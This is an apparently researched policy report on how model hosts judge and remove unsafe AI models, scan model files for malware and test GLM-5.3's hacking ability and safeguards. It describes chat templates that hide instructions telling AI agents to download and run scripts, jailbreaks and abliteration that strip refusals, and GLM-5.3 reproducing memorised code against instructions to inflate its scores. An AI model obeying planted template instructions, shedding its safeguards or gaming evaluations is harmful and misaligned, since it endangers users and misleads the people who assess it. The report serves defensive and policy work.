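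Hugging Face's content policy in force in autumn 2026 is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, part of an archive of companies' terms, records no change up to 21 October 2026. The policy mixes several tests. Its restricted categories, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, include sexual content "used for harassment", which is a test of conduct, and sexual content "created without explicit consent", which is a test of how the content was made. Uploaders must also take steps to minimise the risk that a model "could be used" to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. This is close to a capability test, but ConductAtlas indexes the duty as one for Australian users, so it is unclear whether it applies to anyone else.

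Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate other kinds of content as machine learning develops. ConductAtlas points out that this clause sets no criteria, process or notice requirement. The clause would let the company act against a new danger without rewriting its policy, but an uploader who receives a statement of reasons citing only that clause will learn little about which models are acceptable.

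In August 2023, Hugging Face removed a model that apparently let users make China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing whatever they liked. Staff cited the licence of the underlying software, which forbade "religious and political activities". Hugging Face's policy at the time covered violations of any "applicable License", so it could enforce almost anything a developer wrote into one. The company later attributed the removal request to the rights holder, and Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether there had been official pressure. By contrast, when Chinese authorities sent GitHub similar requests in 2021 and cited Chinese law, GitHub apparently refused to remove the projects worldwide.

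In March 2021, GitHub set off a public argument by removing code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft Exchange, an email server that hacking groups were already breaking into. Security researchers routinely publish such code once a fix is available, and Microsoft owns GitHub, so the removal raised considerable suspicion. The next month, GitHub's *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) proposed separating "actively harmful content" from "at-rest code" that supports research.

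As SecurityWeek quoted it, GitHub's draft policy barred malware or exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". That wording could forbid a researcher's code because a criminal had copied it. Most people who commented were unhappy with the proposal. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) announced a version that explicitly permits dual-use work, which helps both attackers and defenders.

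Under the resulting rule, GitHub assumes that people who post such code mean well. It may restrict a particular copy if attackers are using GitHub's servers to deliver it in an ongoing campaign with very widespread abuse. In most such cases it puts the code behind a login. It removes code only as a last resort, makes restrictions temporary where feasible, and lets owners appeal.

This protects researchers well, but its trigger would seldom apply to a model. An attacker can download the weights once and run them elsewhere, so GitHub's servers would play no part in the attack. A remark at the end of the policy is more useful to a model host. GitHub regards npm, its registry of software components, as a place for installing and running code, not for research. A model host could make the same distinction and allow more in a downloadable file than in a demo or endpoint, where the host helps produce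 the output.

GitHub instead uses a purpose test for AI tools that make abusive material. It bans projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" the creation of child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. Reviewers may consider a project's configuration, marketing, documentation and links, and the help its maintainers give users. This test is harder to evade than one based on names, but the rule does not mention hacking or weapons.

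Civitai moved away from judging a model's purpose. Its 2023 rules allowed models of real people as long as nobody portrayed them in a "mature or suggestive context", so moderators had to work out what each model was for. After Civitai changed its policy in May 2025, it deleted at least 50,000 models designed to recreate real people, according to research described in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Moderators now only have to establish that a model imitates a real person, but the rule also excludes models made for harmless fan art and satire.

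The rules of routers and managed catalogues tend to concern customers. ConductAtlas' *OpenRouter may remove Inputs at sole judgment* records that OpenRouter's terms, as archived in September 2026, allowed it to block any inputs that "in our sole judgment" broke the terms or were objectionable. Inputs are what users send, so the clause does not specify which models OpenRouter would refuse to list. AWS's abuse detection on Bedrock also looks at what customers do, and its lifecycle rules set when a model leaves the catalogue but do not define an unsafe model.

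| Host and rule | What the rule restricts | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, content policy | Listed kinds of harmful, sexual, terrorist and malicious content | A mixture, with purpose central for hacking |
| GitHub, security code | A copy that attackers deliver from GitHub in an active campaign | Conduct |
| GitHub, AI tools | Projects that promote or support three kinds of abuse | Purpose, judged in context |
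| Civitai, since May 2025 | Models that recreate a real person's likeness | A property of the model |
| OpenRouter, terms of service | Users' inputs | The company's own judgment |
| AWS, Bedrock abuse detection | Customers' forbidden uses | Conduct |

### The October 2026 removal

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an abliterated copy of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for offensive cyber use. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found in November that the same uploader still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 to users who accepted conditions on a form. The uploader also offered an unrestricted version of a different model. Other people's models that were openly marketed for offensive security also stayed up. One group said it made its GLM-5.3 derivative for such work and claimed that the model had produced ransomware and working keyloggers,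 which record what a victim types, in its tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces the relevant clause, which covers content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". The word "unauthorized" matters because companies legitimately pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. GitHub hosts a standard toolkit for this work that includes the exploits behind WannaCry, a worldwide ransomware attack. A model's name can therefore show that it is meant for attacking systems without showing that the attacks are unauthorized.

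The policy also bars content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Ransomware has few authorised uses, so the derivative whose makers boasted that it produced ransomware seems to fit the policy at least as well as the copy that Hugging Face removed. The company may have had unpublished evidence about the removed copy, but the public facts do not explain why it treated the two models differently.

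It is also unclear how a model "attempts" to generate anything, since it produces nothing until someone sends a request. Read broadly, the phrase would cover any model that writes malware when asked. Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", and many of them could fall under that reading. The company evidently does not read the phrase that way, because many of these models remain. ConductAtlas shows the clause under the heading "Platform Abuse, Security Violations and Spam", and the same list includes unauthorised bots and cryptocurrency mining. The clause's drafters may have been thinking mainly of attacks on or through Hugging Face.

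Hugging Face left up models that stated much the same purpose as the one it removed. Their uploaders had not evaded the rule by choosing clever names, which is a separate problem. Perhaps the company acted on a complaint about a single page and did not search for similar ones. Better enforcement could fix that. Spending ten minutes on the page of each of 6,500 models would take one reviewer about 1,080 hours, or roughly half a year of work. A large host could easily manage that, though new uploads would keep arriving.

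The uploader's other GLM-5.3 copy is a harder problem, because purpose depends on how someone offers a model, not on its weights. A university laboratory might upload the same abliterated weights to study how refusals work. A purpose test would then, as intended, remove the uploader's copy and keep the laboratory's, but an attacker could use either. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process "turns a model into an answering machine". He has an interest in saying so, but he is right that an abliterated model need not be meant for crime.

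A host can make a purpose test fairer by considering more than a model's name. Transformer found a video model of a young actress that did not mention pornography in its file name, but its uploader kept it in a directory with many models clearly made for pornography. Under GitHub's approach, a reviewer could count the directory as evidence. A reviewer could also consider the uploader's other abliterated models when judging the removed GLM-5.3 copy. But this only works until the uploader opens a new account and writes a neutral description. Uploaders also choose their models' tags, so if Hugging Face began removing every model tagged "uncensored", many would stop using the tag.

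So a host can apply a purpose test consistently to how people advertise models, but to treat equally dangerous weights alike, it needs a test of the weights themselves.

### A model rule and three decisions

Under the following rule, the host judges a model by its purpose if the uploader has made that purpose clear, and tests the model otherwise. The rule leaves open whether the host should restrict or withdraw an unsafe model.

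1. A model is unsafe if its files or samples contain illegal material, or if the law forbids the host to supply it.
2. A model is unsafe if the evidence as a whole shows that the uploader offers it for harassment, sexual images of real people without their consent, attacks on computer systems without the owner's permission, or weapons that could kill many people. The evidence includes the name, instructions, samples, training data, links and the uploader's other models.
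3. A model is unsafe if it can give serious practical help with any of those harms and its safeguards do not reliably prevent this. What the host knows about the original model's abilities also applies to its abliterated and compressed copies.
4. The host suspends a demo, endpoint or provider that produces forbidden material in reply to ordinary requests, takes part in an attack, or serves a different model from the one named. This alone does not make the model's files unsafe.
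5. A finding about the weights applies to every copy of them, whatever its name. The host tells the uploader which clause it applied and on what evidence, and offers an appeal.

Clause 3 counts a model as unsafe only if it has both a dangerous ability and weak safeguards. A small abliterated model that can't do much passes, and so does a powerful model with strong safeguards. "Serious practical help" and "reliably" are matters of degree, so the host would have to publish the tests and thresholds it uses to judge them.

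Under clause 4, the host would remove GPT-4chan's demo because harmless tweets were enough to make the model produce slurs. The host would probably keep the model's files. Kilcher let the model post on a forum already full of such material and then stopped it, which is weak evidence that he was offering it for harassment. Clause 3 would apply only if the model made harassment much easier than other available models did. This result is close to the chief executive's first proposal and milder than what Hugging Face finally did. A host that considers automated hate speech a serious harm in itself could add it to clause 2, but would then need a way to protect research on toxic speech.

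The rule would treat the two abliterated GLM-5.3 copies from one uploader the same way. The advertised copy might fail clause 2, depending on whether its page was aimed at authorised testers, but clause 3 would decide both cases if the host's tests confirmed that the original can build working exploits and that the copies no longer refuse. Neither the new name nor a form that lets in anyone who ticks a box would change the result. The same reasoning could also apply to the unaltered GLM-5.3 if its safeguards proved as easy to get round as Anthropic's researchers report. That would be awkward for a host whose customers rely on the model, but a host that exempts the original and removes the copies should be able to show a real difference in how hard they are to misuse.

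The host would keep the Xi Jinping singing model, since no clause covers political satire that is lawful where the host offers it. If the owner of the underlying software complained about its licence, the host would handle and record the complaint as a copyright dispute.

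## Scanning model files for malicious code

In the narrowest sense, a model is unsafe if loading its files runs malicious code, regardless of the model's output. Once a host has found such a file, deciding whether to withdraw the model is easier than in most cases. An uploader has no good reason to hide a password stealer in a model, so the host doesn't have to weigh harmful uses against legitimate ones, as it would with an abliterated model.

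A malicious model file harms whoever loads it. For a repository, that is usually the user who downloaded the file. Inference providers and managed catalogues load files themselves, so an attack endangers both the host and any customer whose requests pass through the infected machines. A router depends on its providers to check their files.

### Why loading a model can run code

To share a model, a developer saves it to a file, which the user's software later loads to rebuild the model in memory. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores a list of instructions for rebuilding them. Some of these instructions call functions with values supplied by the file. They normally restore the model's numbers, but an attacker can use them to run commands on the user's computer while the file is loading, before the user has given the model any input. PyTorch, a very popular toolkit for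 building models, uses pickle by default to save them.

Safetensors, a format first released in September 2022, stores only the weights and a short description of how they are arranged, so a program that reads the file has no instructions to execute. Hugging Face recommends it as the secure alternative to pickle and says the security firm Trail of Bits has audited it.

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) describes limits of the safetensors format, which can't save a model's architecture (the layout of its computations) or the state of an unfinished training run. The architecture usually comes from a standard software library instead, but sometimes it comes from Python files that the uploader puts beside the weights. Those files can be malicious even when the weights are harmless. Hugging Face's Transformers library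 prompts users for permission before it runs such code. But the CERT Coordination Center warned in *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) that some versions copied one such file to the user's disk before the prompt, and left it there if the user said no.

A repository could refuse all pickle files, but it would lose many older models. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* concedes that pickle "isn't going anywhere soon", and *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (Trail of Bits, 2025) still called its use pervasive three years after safetensors appeared. A managed catalogue or inference provider can more easily require safetensors because it chooses which models to load.

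### How common malicious files are

In March 2024, Casey and colleagues listed all 555,755 model repositories then on Hugging Face and downloaded the 4,023 most popular. These contained 22,834 model files, of which 13,466 (59%) used formats the researchers class as unsafe. To test whether these formats could carry an attack, they inserted harmless code that wrote a small text file. The insertion worked in 10,096 of the 10,528 files they tried, or 96%.

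These figures measure how many files an attacker could have used. They come only from popular repositories, and the definition of "unsafe" is broad. In ONNX, a common format, the attack works only if the victim also runs the hidden code, which the researchers acknowledge makes the attack less subtle.

The researchers then looked for real attacks by loading 12,973 files in an isolated environment and recording what each one did. Their tool raised 86 alarms, but only 14 of the files were malicious, about one in 900 of those tested. Nine opened a connection that would let an outsider control the computer. The other five seem to have been experiments, such as a file that opened a web browser and printed a message.

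JFrog, another security firm, had separately flagged about 100 models on Hugging Face. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that many of them apparently came from a South Korean research network, so they too may have been researchers' tests. A host should still block such files, because a test attack can harm anyone who downloads it.

Later counts are larger but harder to interpret. Protect AI, whose scanner Hugging Face has used since October 2024, announced in *4M Models Scanned* that it had scanned more than four million models. InstaTunnel's *Model Weight "Mirror Squatting"* (2026), a secondary source, repeats Protect AI's figures for April 2025: 4.47 million model versions and 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues". A suspicious issue need not be an attack, so the total is not a usable estimate of how many files were malicious.

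### What the scanners check and what users see

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company runs every file through the antivirus program ClamAV each time someone saves a change to a repository. A second scanner, Picklescan, lists the functions a pickle file would call and marks the dangerous ones, without loading the file. Protect AI and JFrog also scan model files. Since October 2025, the site has also shown results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for malware, and Cisco has supplied an updated version of ClamAV.

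Users see a badge beside each file and a warning on the repository if any file is unsafe. A file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. In 2024, Casey and colleagues found that Hugging Face's scanner had flagged only 38% of the files in formats they considered unsafe, mainly because it covered only pickle and related formats. They also looked up one of the nine files that gave an outsider control. The scanner had flagged the function that file called, but a user would have had to know what the function could do to recognize the danger.

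Users can still download a model after Hugging Face has flagged it as unsafe. In May 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described one such model, whose files collected information about the user's computer and contacted an outside server. Hugging Face advises the owner of a flagged repository to remove the suspicious file, but this helps little when the owner is the attacker. In the documented cases where Hugging Face itself blocked a model, it generally did so after an outside researcher had reported the model.

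Companies that take models from Hugging Face can be stricter. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* gives a sample rule that rejects any model unless Hugging Face has finished scanning it and marked it safe. Models without a finished scan have to wait, which is sensible for an inference provider that can accept a short delay.

### Malicious files that passed the scans

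In early 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that gave an attacker control of the computer that loaded them. heise online's *Hugging Face: Malicious ML models uncovered on development platform* reports that ClamAV and Protect AI found no problem, while Picklescan apparently did not recognise one of the files as a pickle. The uploader had packed the files in an unusual way and damaged them just after the malicious part, so the harmful code could still run but security tools could not analyse the files properly.

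Picklescan also had a more general weakness because it looked only for functions on a list of known dangers. Researchers at the security firm Checkmarx had found dangerous functions that weren't on the list. Trail of Bits' tool, Fickling, instead permits only functions known to be safe. That should catch more attacks but also reject some unusual models that are harmless.

Região de Águeda's *Exemplos de Máquina de Aprendizagem Maliciosos foram encontradas na Face Abrace*, a poorly translated news item, says that Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours of the report and improved Picklescan's handling of broken files. A year later, in March 2026, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* described a similar failure, in which a fake language model stayed up for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner had either reported "No issue" or not yet finished.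 The attacker had used an old version of PyTorch's format, a trick researchers had already documented. A size check would have exposed the file, which was 10.2 kilobytes, while real weights for that model family take up hundreds of megabytes.

Attackers can also leave the weights unchanged and put malicious code in another file in the repository. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reported a repository that copied an OpenAI model's page and included a Python script that installed a password stealer. According to The Hacker News (2026), the repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated the number. Researchers then found six more repositories with a similar script.

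Other attacks use a host's pages without any malicious model. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes 3,501 Spaces that led visitors to malware on another website. Hugging Face disabled them after JFrog reported them. Scanning model files would not have caught these pages, but a host could notice that 175 accounts had put them all up on a single day.

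### The November 2026 malware

A chat template is a small program, supplied with a language model, that arranges the user's messages into the form the model expects. It can also add instructions the user never sees. GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, stores the template in the same file as the weights.

Pillar Security (2025) warned in July that attackers could hide instructions in these templates, and that a repository's page could display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one. The company had told Hugging Face a month earlier. By its account, the platforms it contacted did not consider this a vulnerability of theirs and left users to vet the models. In the company's later tests, altered templates cut models' factual accuracy from 90% to 15% when a trigger phrase appeared and had no measurable effect otherwise. The files passed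 every automated scan on Hugging Face.

In November 2026, a security researcher named Düzgün scanned 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report, says the five had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a Hong Kong report that credits the research group Malspark, dates that figure to 27 November. It says that by 29 November the total had reached 2,807 and Hugging Face had removed all five.

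Two of the models came from one new account, which advertised them as "abliterated" and "uncensored". The uploader had hidden a Windows program in a part of each file that software for running models ignores. The chat template made the model begin every answer with a command. Chatting with the model did no harm by itself, but a user who ran the command started the program, which could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam.

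The template was harmless at first. Head Topics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a summary of a Japanese report, dates the uploads to 14 and 16 November and the template change to 26 November. It says the hidden program was there from the start, whereas 黃 describes the early files as clean. If Head Topics is right, a scan on the first day could have found the program, but not the instructions for users to run it, which were added later. Head Topics also suggests that loading the new template was enough to start the malware. The other two reports say the user had to run the command, which fits better with what a template normally does.

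The other three models, from a second account, were meant for programming. When certain words appeared, their templates gave AI agents (programs that can operate a computer on the user's behalf) instructions to download and run a script. An agent allowed to act without confirmation could have done so unnoticed. The researcher could not establish what the script did.

Five repositories in 3.27 million is a tiny share, but Düzgün's scan seems to have concentrated on GGUF files and may have missed malicious pickle files. *Canary*, a self-published audit of 185,000 GGUF models, claims to have found 24 malicious templates. Its count includes templates that secretly change a model's answers without installing anything, so the two results don't contradict each other.

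Moving to safetensors would not have prevented this kind of attack, because those models also need a template, usually in a separate file. Hugging Face already scans after every change, so the update on 26 November should have triggered a new scan, but that helps only if the scanner examines templates. A host could fill each changed template with a sample conversation and compare the result with the previous version's. It could also have caught the first two models by asking each a single question, because the command appeared at the start of the answer. That would probably have missed the other three, which needed particular words to trigger them.

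### When to block a file

Blocking every file that sets off an alarm would also block many harmless ones. In the study by Casey and colleagues, 72 of the 86 alarms were false. But all 72 came from the same harmless behaviour, a brief network test within the user's own computer, so a reviewer who had understood the first could have written an exception for the rest. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, JFrog's tool examines any code it finds because code in a model file is not always malicious.

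A host could therefore act according to how strong the evidence is:

| Result of the scan | What the host does |
|---|---|
| Known malware, or code that gives an outsider access | Blocks the file at once and has a person review it |
| Scan unfinished, or file unreadable | Marks the file "not scanned" and holds it back if the account is new |
| New commands or links in a chat template | Keeps offering the previous version until a person has read the change |
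| Unusual code with a plausible purpose | Explains in a label what the code does and allows downloads |
| Nothing suspicious | Publishes the file and rescans it when the repository or the scanner changes |

Hosts should scan scripts, templates and other metadata as well as weights, using the files that users will download. They should rescan files after the scanner improves, because an attacker may have uploaded a file before anyone knew the trick it uses. When a host confirms an attack, it should also search other repositories for the same code, as researchers did in the OpenAI impersonation case.

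None of these checks test the model's answers. The abliterated copy that an intruder installed at Prime Intellect could have passed all of them, because abliteration removes a model's refusals by changing only the values of some of its weights. A file scanner would also miss a backdoor trained into the weights.

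## Testing a language model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards

A model whose files contain no malware can still help someone break into a hospital's computers. To find out how much it helps, a host has to run the model and test its capabilities and safeguards. A capability test measures what the model can do, such as how often it builds a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). A safeguard test measures how often the model refuses such work and how easily a user can get around its refusals.

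A model's capability score means little without its rate of complying with harmful requests, and vice versa. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*, when testers used publicly known ways to get around refusals, DeepSeek's models complied with harmful requests in 95 to 100% of tests and the American models in 5 to 12%. DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 74%. A host that looked only at safeguards would have ranked DeepSeek's models as far more dangerous and missed that GPT-5 was better at the hacking exercises.

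Anthropic regarded Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits on its own, and released it only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A host that judged the model only by its capabilities would have rejected it, even though few attackers could get access to it.

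The risk from a single attempt to misuse a model is roughly the chance of getting past the safeguards multiplied by the chance that the model then succeeds, so it is close to zero if either chance is. Several groups have published measurements for GLM-5.3, the open-weight model whose abliterated copies caused trouble at Hugging Face, and neither chance is close to zero.

### The GLM-5.3 evaluations

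On 14 August 2026, Zhipu AI, known as Z.ai outside China, announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Meanwhile, only selected security partners could use the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and have no plan to drop the requirement.

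CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far, but estimated that it was about four months behind leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

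CAISI's assessments of two other Chinese models show how it designs such tests. For GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, CAISI ran its own evaluations, added the developer's reported results, and compared the model with earlier leading models from both countries. It combined the benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. On the resulting scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten (NIST, 2026). A model that has a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance with 400 more points.

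For Kimi K3, another open-weight model, CAISI also broke exploit development into milestones and counted the tasks in which the model reached each one. These counts distinguish a model that often gets partway through an exploit from one that completes it.

Anthropic's report followed on 29 September. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes two kinds of test, all run in isolated environments. In the automated tests, models worked alone on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, and on 100 randomly selected tasks from an internal benchmark, which required them to take full control of what a program does next. In the others, researchers worked with GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session, the model found several in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on the computer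 of someone who visited a malicious page. Such a session shows that the attack is possible but not how often the model would succeed, and the result depends partly on the researchers' skill.

The Straits Times also reports a test by the security research firm Irregular that used simulated multi-stage attacks. Z.ai had published its own ExploitBench scores at launch, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reproduces them. These scores include credit for partial progress, so they are much higher than Anthropic's counts of complete exploits.

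| Tester | Measure | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits on ExploitBench | 50 of 410 runs | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Full control of a program, internal tasks | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6%; GLM-5.2: none |
| Z.ai | Progress towards exploits on ExploitBench | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a separate test that was not identical |

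Anthropic's figures suggest that GLM-5.3 has nearly caught up, while CAISI emphasises how far behind it is, but the two findings differ less than they seem to. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview roughly four months before GLM-5.3 appeared, so a model that matches Mythos Preview is about four months behind. By August, American developers had stronger models such as Mythos 5, and GLM-5.3 looks considerably weaker than those.

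Other estimates of the lag are a little longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, on an index by the research organisation Epoch AI. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and another open model, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

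For a host, comparing a model with those attackers could already get is more useful than comparing it with the leading American models. Attackers could already download Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but not Mythos Preview. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that both downloadable models scored 0% on Anthropic's internal tasks. By that comparison, GLM-5.3 gave attackers a new capability.

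### How much of the difference is chance

Fifty successes in 410 runs is 12.2%. Each run depends partly on luck, so another 410 runs would probably give a somewhat different count. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions. For *x* successes in *n* runs, with *p* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

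(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives a range of about 9.4 to 15.7% for GLM-5.3 and about 10.7 to 17.3% for Mythos Preview, which had 56 successes (13.7%). Mythos Preview's success rate is 1.5 percentage points higher, with an interval from 3.1 points in favour of GLM-5.3 to 6.1 points in favour of Mythos Preview. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about half the time.

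Anthropic's test doesn't show that Mythos Preview is better at this benchmark. It also doesn't show that the two models are equal, because a lead of five or six points for Mythos Preview would fit the data too. A tester would need about 8,200 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.5 points.

These calculations treat all 410 runs as independent, which they probably were not. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, so 410 runs presumably means ten attempts at each. If a model nearly always solves a few tasks and never solves the rest, repeated attempts add very little information about how it would do on other software. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per task and *ρ* measures how similar the results on one task are, from 0 (no more similar than results on different tasks) to 1 (identical).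 With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, which is only a guess, the 410 runs are equivalent to about 75 independent ones, and the interval for GLM-5.3 widens to about 7 to 22%.

When two models attempt the same tasks, a tester can compare them somewhat more precisely by comparing their results on each task. But to learn how a model would do against software in general, adding new tasks helps more than repeating the same ones.

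Small samples can still reveal a large difference. Irregular's result of 3 of 13 has an interval of about 8 to 50%, and the result of 9 of 10 has one of about 60 to 98%. The intervals don't overlap, but the scenarios differed, so some of the gap may come from the tests. On Anthropic's internal tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4 of 100 and GLM-5.2 at none, but two equally able models would show a difference that large about one time in eight. Several tests together give stronger evidence that GLM-5.3 improved on its predecessor. One is a Japanese government evaluation published on 30 October, which found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double GLM-5.2's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

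A low success rate per run can also understate the risk, because an attacker can try again. If runs were independent and each had a 12.2% chance of success, ten runs would have a 73% chance of producing at least one working exploit. Repeated attempts are also cheap. Kumari reports that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. A host should therefore report how many tasks a model solved at least once, and in how many attempts, as well as the success rate per run.

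### Correct answers from memory

Repeating a test does not help if it measures the wrong thing. In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined contained memorised code. Someone who counted only correct answers would have assumed that the model had worked them out.

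This weakens scores on benchmarks of published flaws, such as the 84.5% that Z.ai reported on CyberGym, because a model may have seen the solutions in training. It doesn't invalidate the result on the simulated attacks, which came from a different evaluation. A memorised exploit is still dangerous because it works against a computer whose owner has not installed the fix, but it doesn't show that the model can attack software whose flaws nobody has described. To test that, a host needs flaws made public after the model's training ended, and somebody has to read what the model did in the runs it passed.

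### How the safeguards failed

The released GLM-5.3 refuses plain harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models do, according to Tom's Hardware. A host that checked only this refusal rate would have approved the model.

Fasano and colleagues then tried simple techniques for getting past the refusals, which worked in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests, depending on the test conditions. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Irregular saw no refusals in its tests, which consisted of offensive tasks in simulated networks.

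A refusal rate measures how often a model refuses a particular set of requests, presented in a particular way. A useful safeguard test also includes legitimate requests, such as Hugging Face's requests to analyse attack logs, which commercial models declined.

Multiplying the two rates, as at the start of this section, gives a rough idea of the combined risk. If a user gets past the safeguards 64% of the time and GLM-5.3 then completes an exploit 12.2% of the time, about 8% of attempts succeed. If the user always gets past them, 12.2% succeed. This is only an illustration, because the safeguard and exploit tests used different tasks. If the same attacks fail on another model, its combined risk is near zero, however capable it is.

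Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai described systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to make it reject malicious tasks. But the screening and monitoring run on the computers that serve the model, so someone who downloads the weights gets only the protection from training. A host that offers GLM-5.3 on its own machines has to supply its own filters, and a test of Z.ai's service would overstate how well the host's version is protected. Similarly, when CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, it ran downloaded weights so that the results would describe the models rather than one company's service.

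Even the training offers little protection once people have the weights. Anthropic made abliterated copies of both GLM-5.3 models, and the refusal rate fell to 6% for the full model and 14% for Flash. Kumari adds that the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks, which agrees with Prime Intellect's measurements on its altered DeepSeek model. NIST gives the same warning about GLM-5.2, although its refusals were somewhat harder to get round than those of other Chinese open-weight models.

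A repository should assume that determined attackers will remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Testing those safeguards is therefore nearly irrelevant to the risk from such attackers, and the repository should judge the model mainly by its capability. A managed catalogue or inference provider can rely more on safeguards because it keeps control of the weights and the filters, so it could reasonably accept a model that a repository rejects.

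Tom's Hardware objects that few criminals could afford to run an abliterated GLM-5.3. Renting eight suitable chips costs about $30 an hour, and it estimates that generating 100 million tokens (word fragments) would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. That estimate assumes a single slow stream of text, whereas a commercial provider spreads the cost of its machines over many customers at once. The hardware is therefore an obstacle to amateurs only as long as no inference provider sells them access to the altered model.

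### The testers' interests

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and argues for limits on the spread of such capabilities. Tom's Hardware speculates that Anthropic's report may reflect commercial hostility to cheap open-weight models. Some of the report's measurements need more corroboration than others, though Anthropic's interests don't make them wrong.

The capability result is easier to believe. Anthropic reported that it could not clearly beat a rival model whose weights anyone can download. That admission doesn't help Anthropic promote its own models, though it does strengthen the company's case for restrictions. Z.ai had itself warned of the model's hacking ability, and CAISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute all found it unusually strong for an open model.

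The comparison of safeguards favours Anthropic more directly, because Anthropic chose the attacks and its own model, Claude, passed. Irregular's finding that GLM-5.3 refused nothing supports the result for GLM-5.3 but doesn't confirm that Claude would withstand other attacks. A host that wants to compare the two models' safeguards should have someone other than Anthropic choose the attacks, including some that Anthropic hasn't had a chance to defend against.

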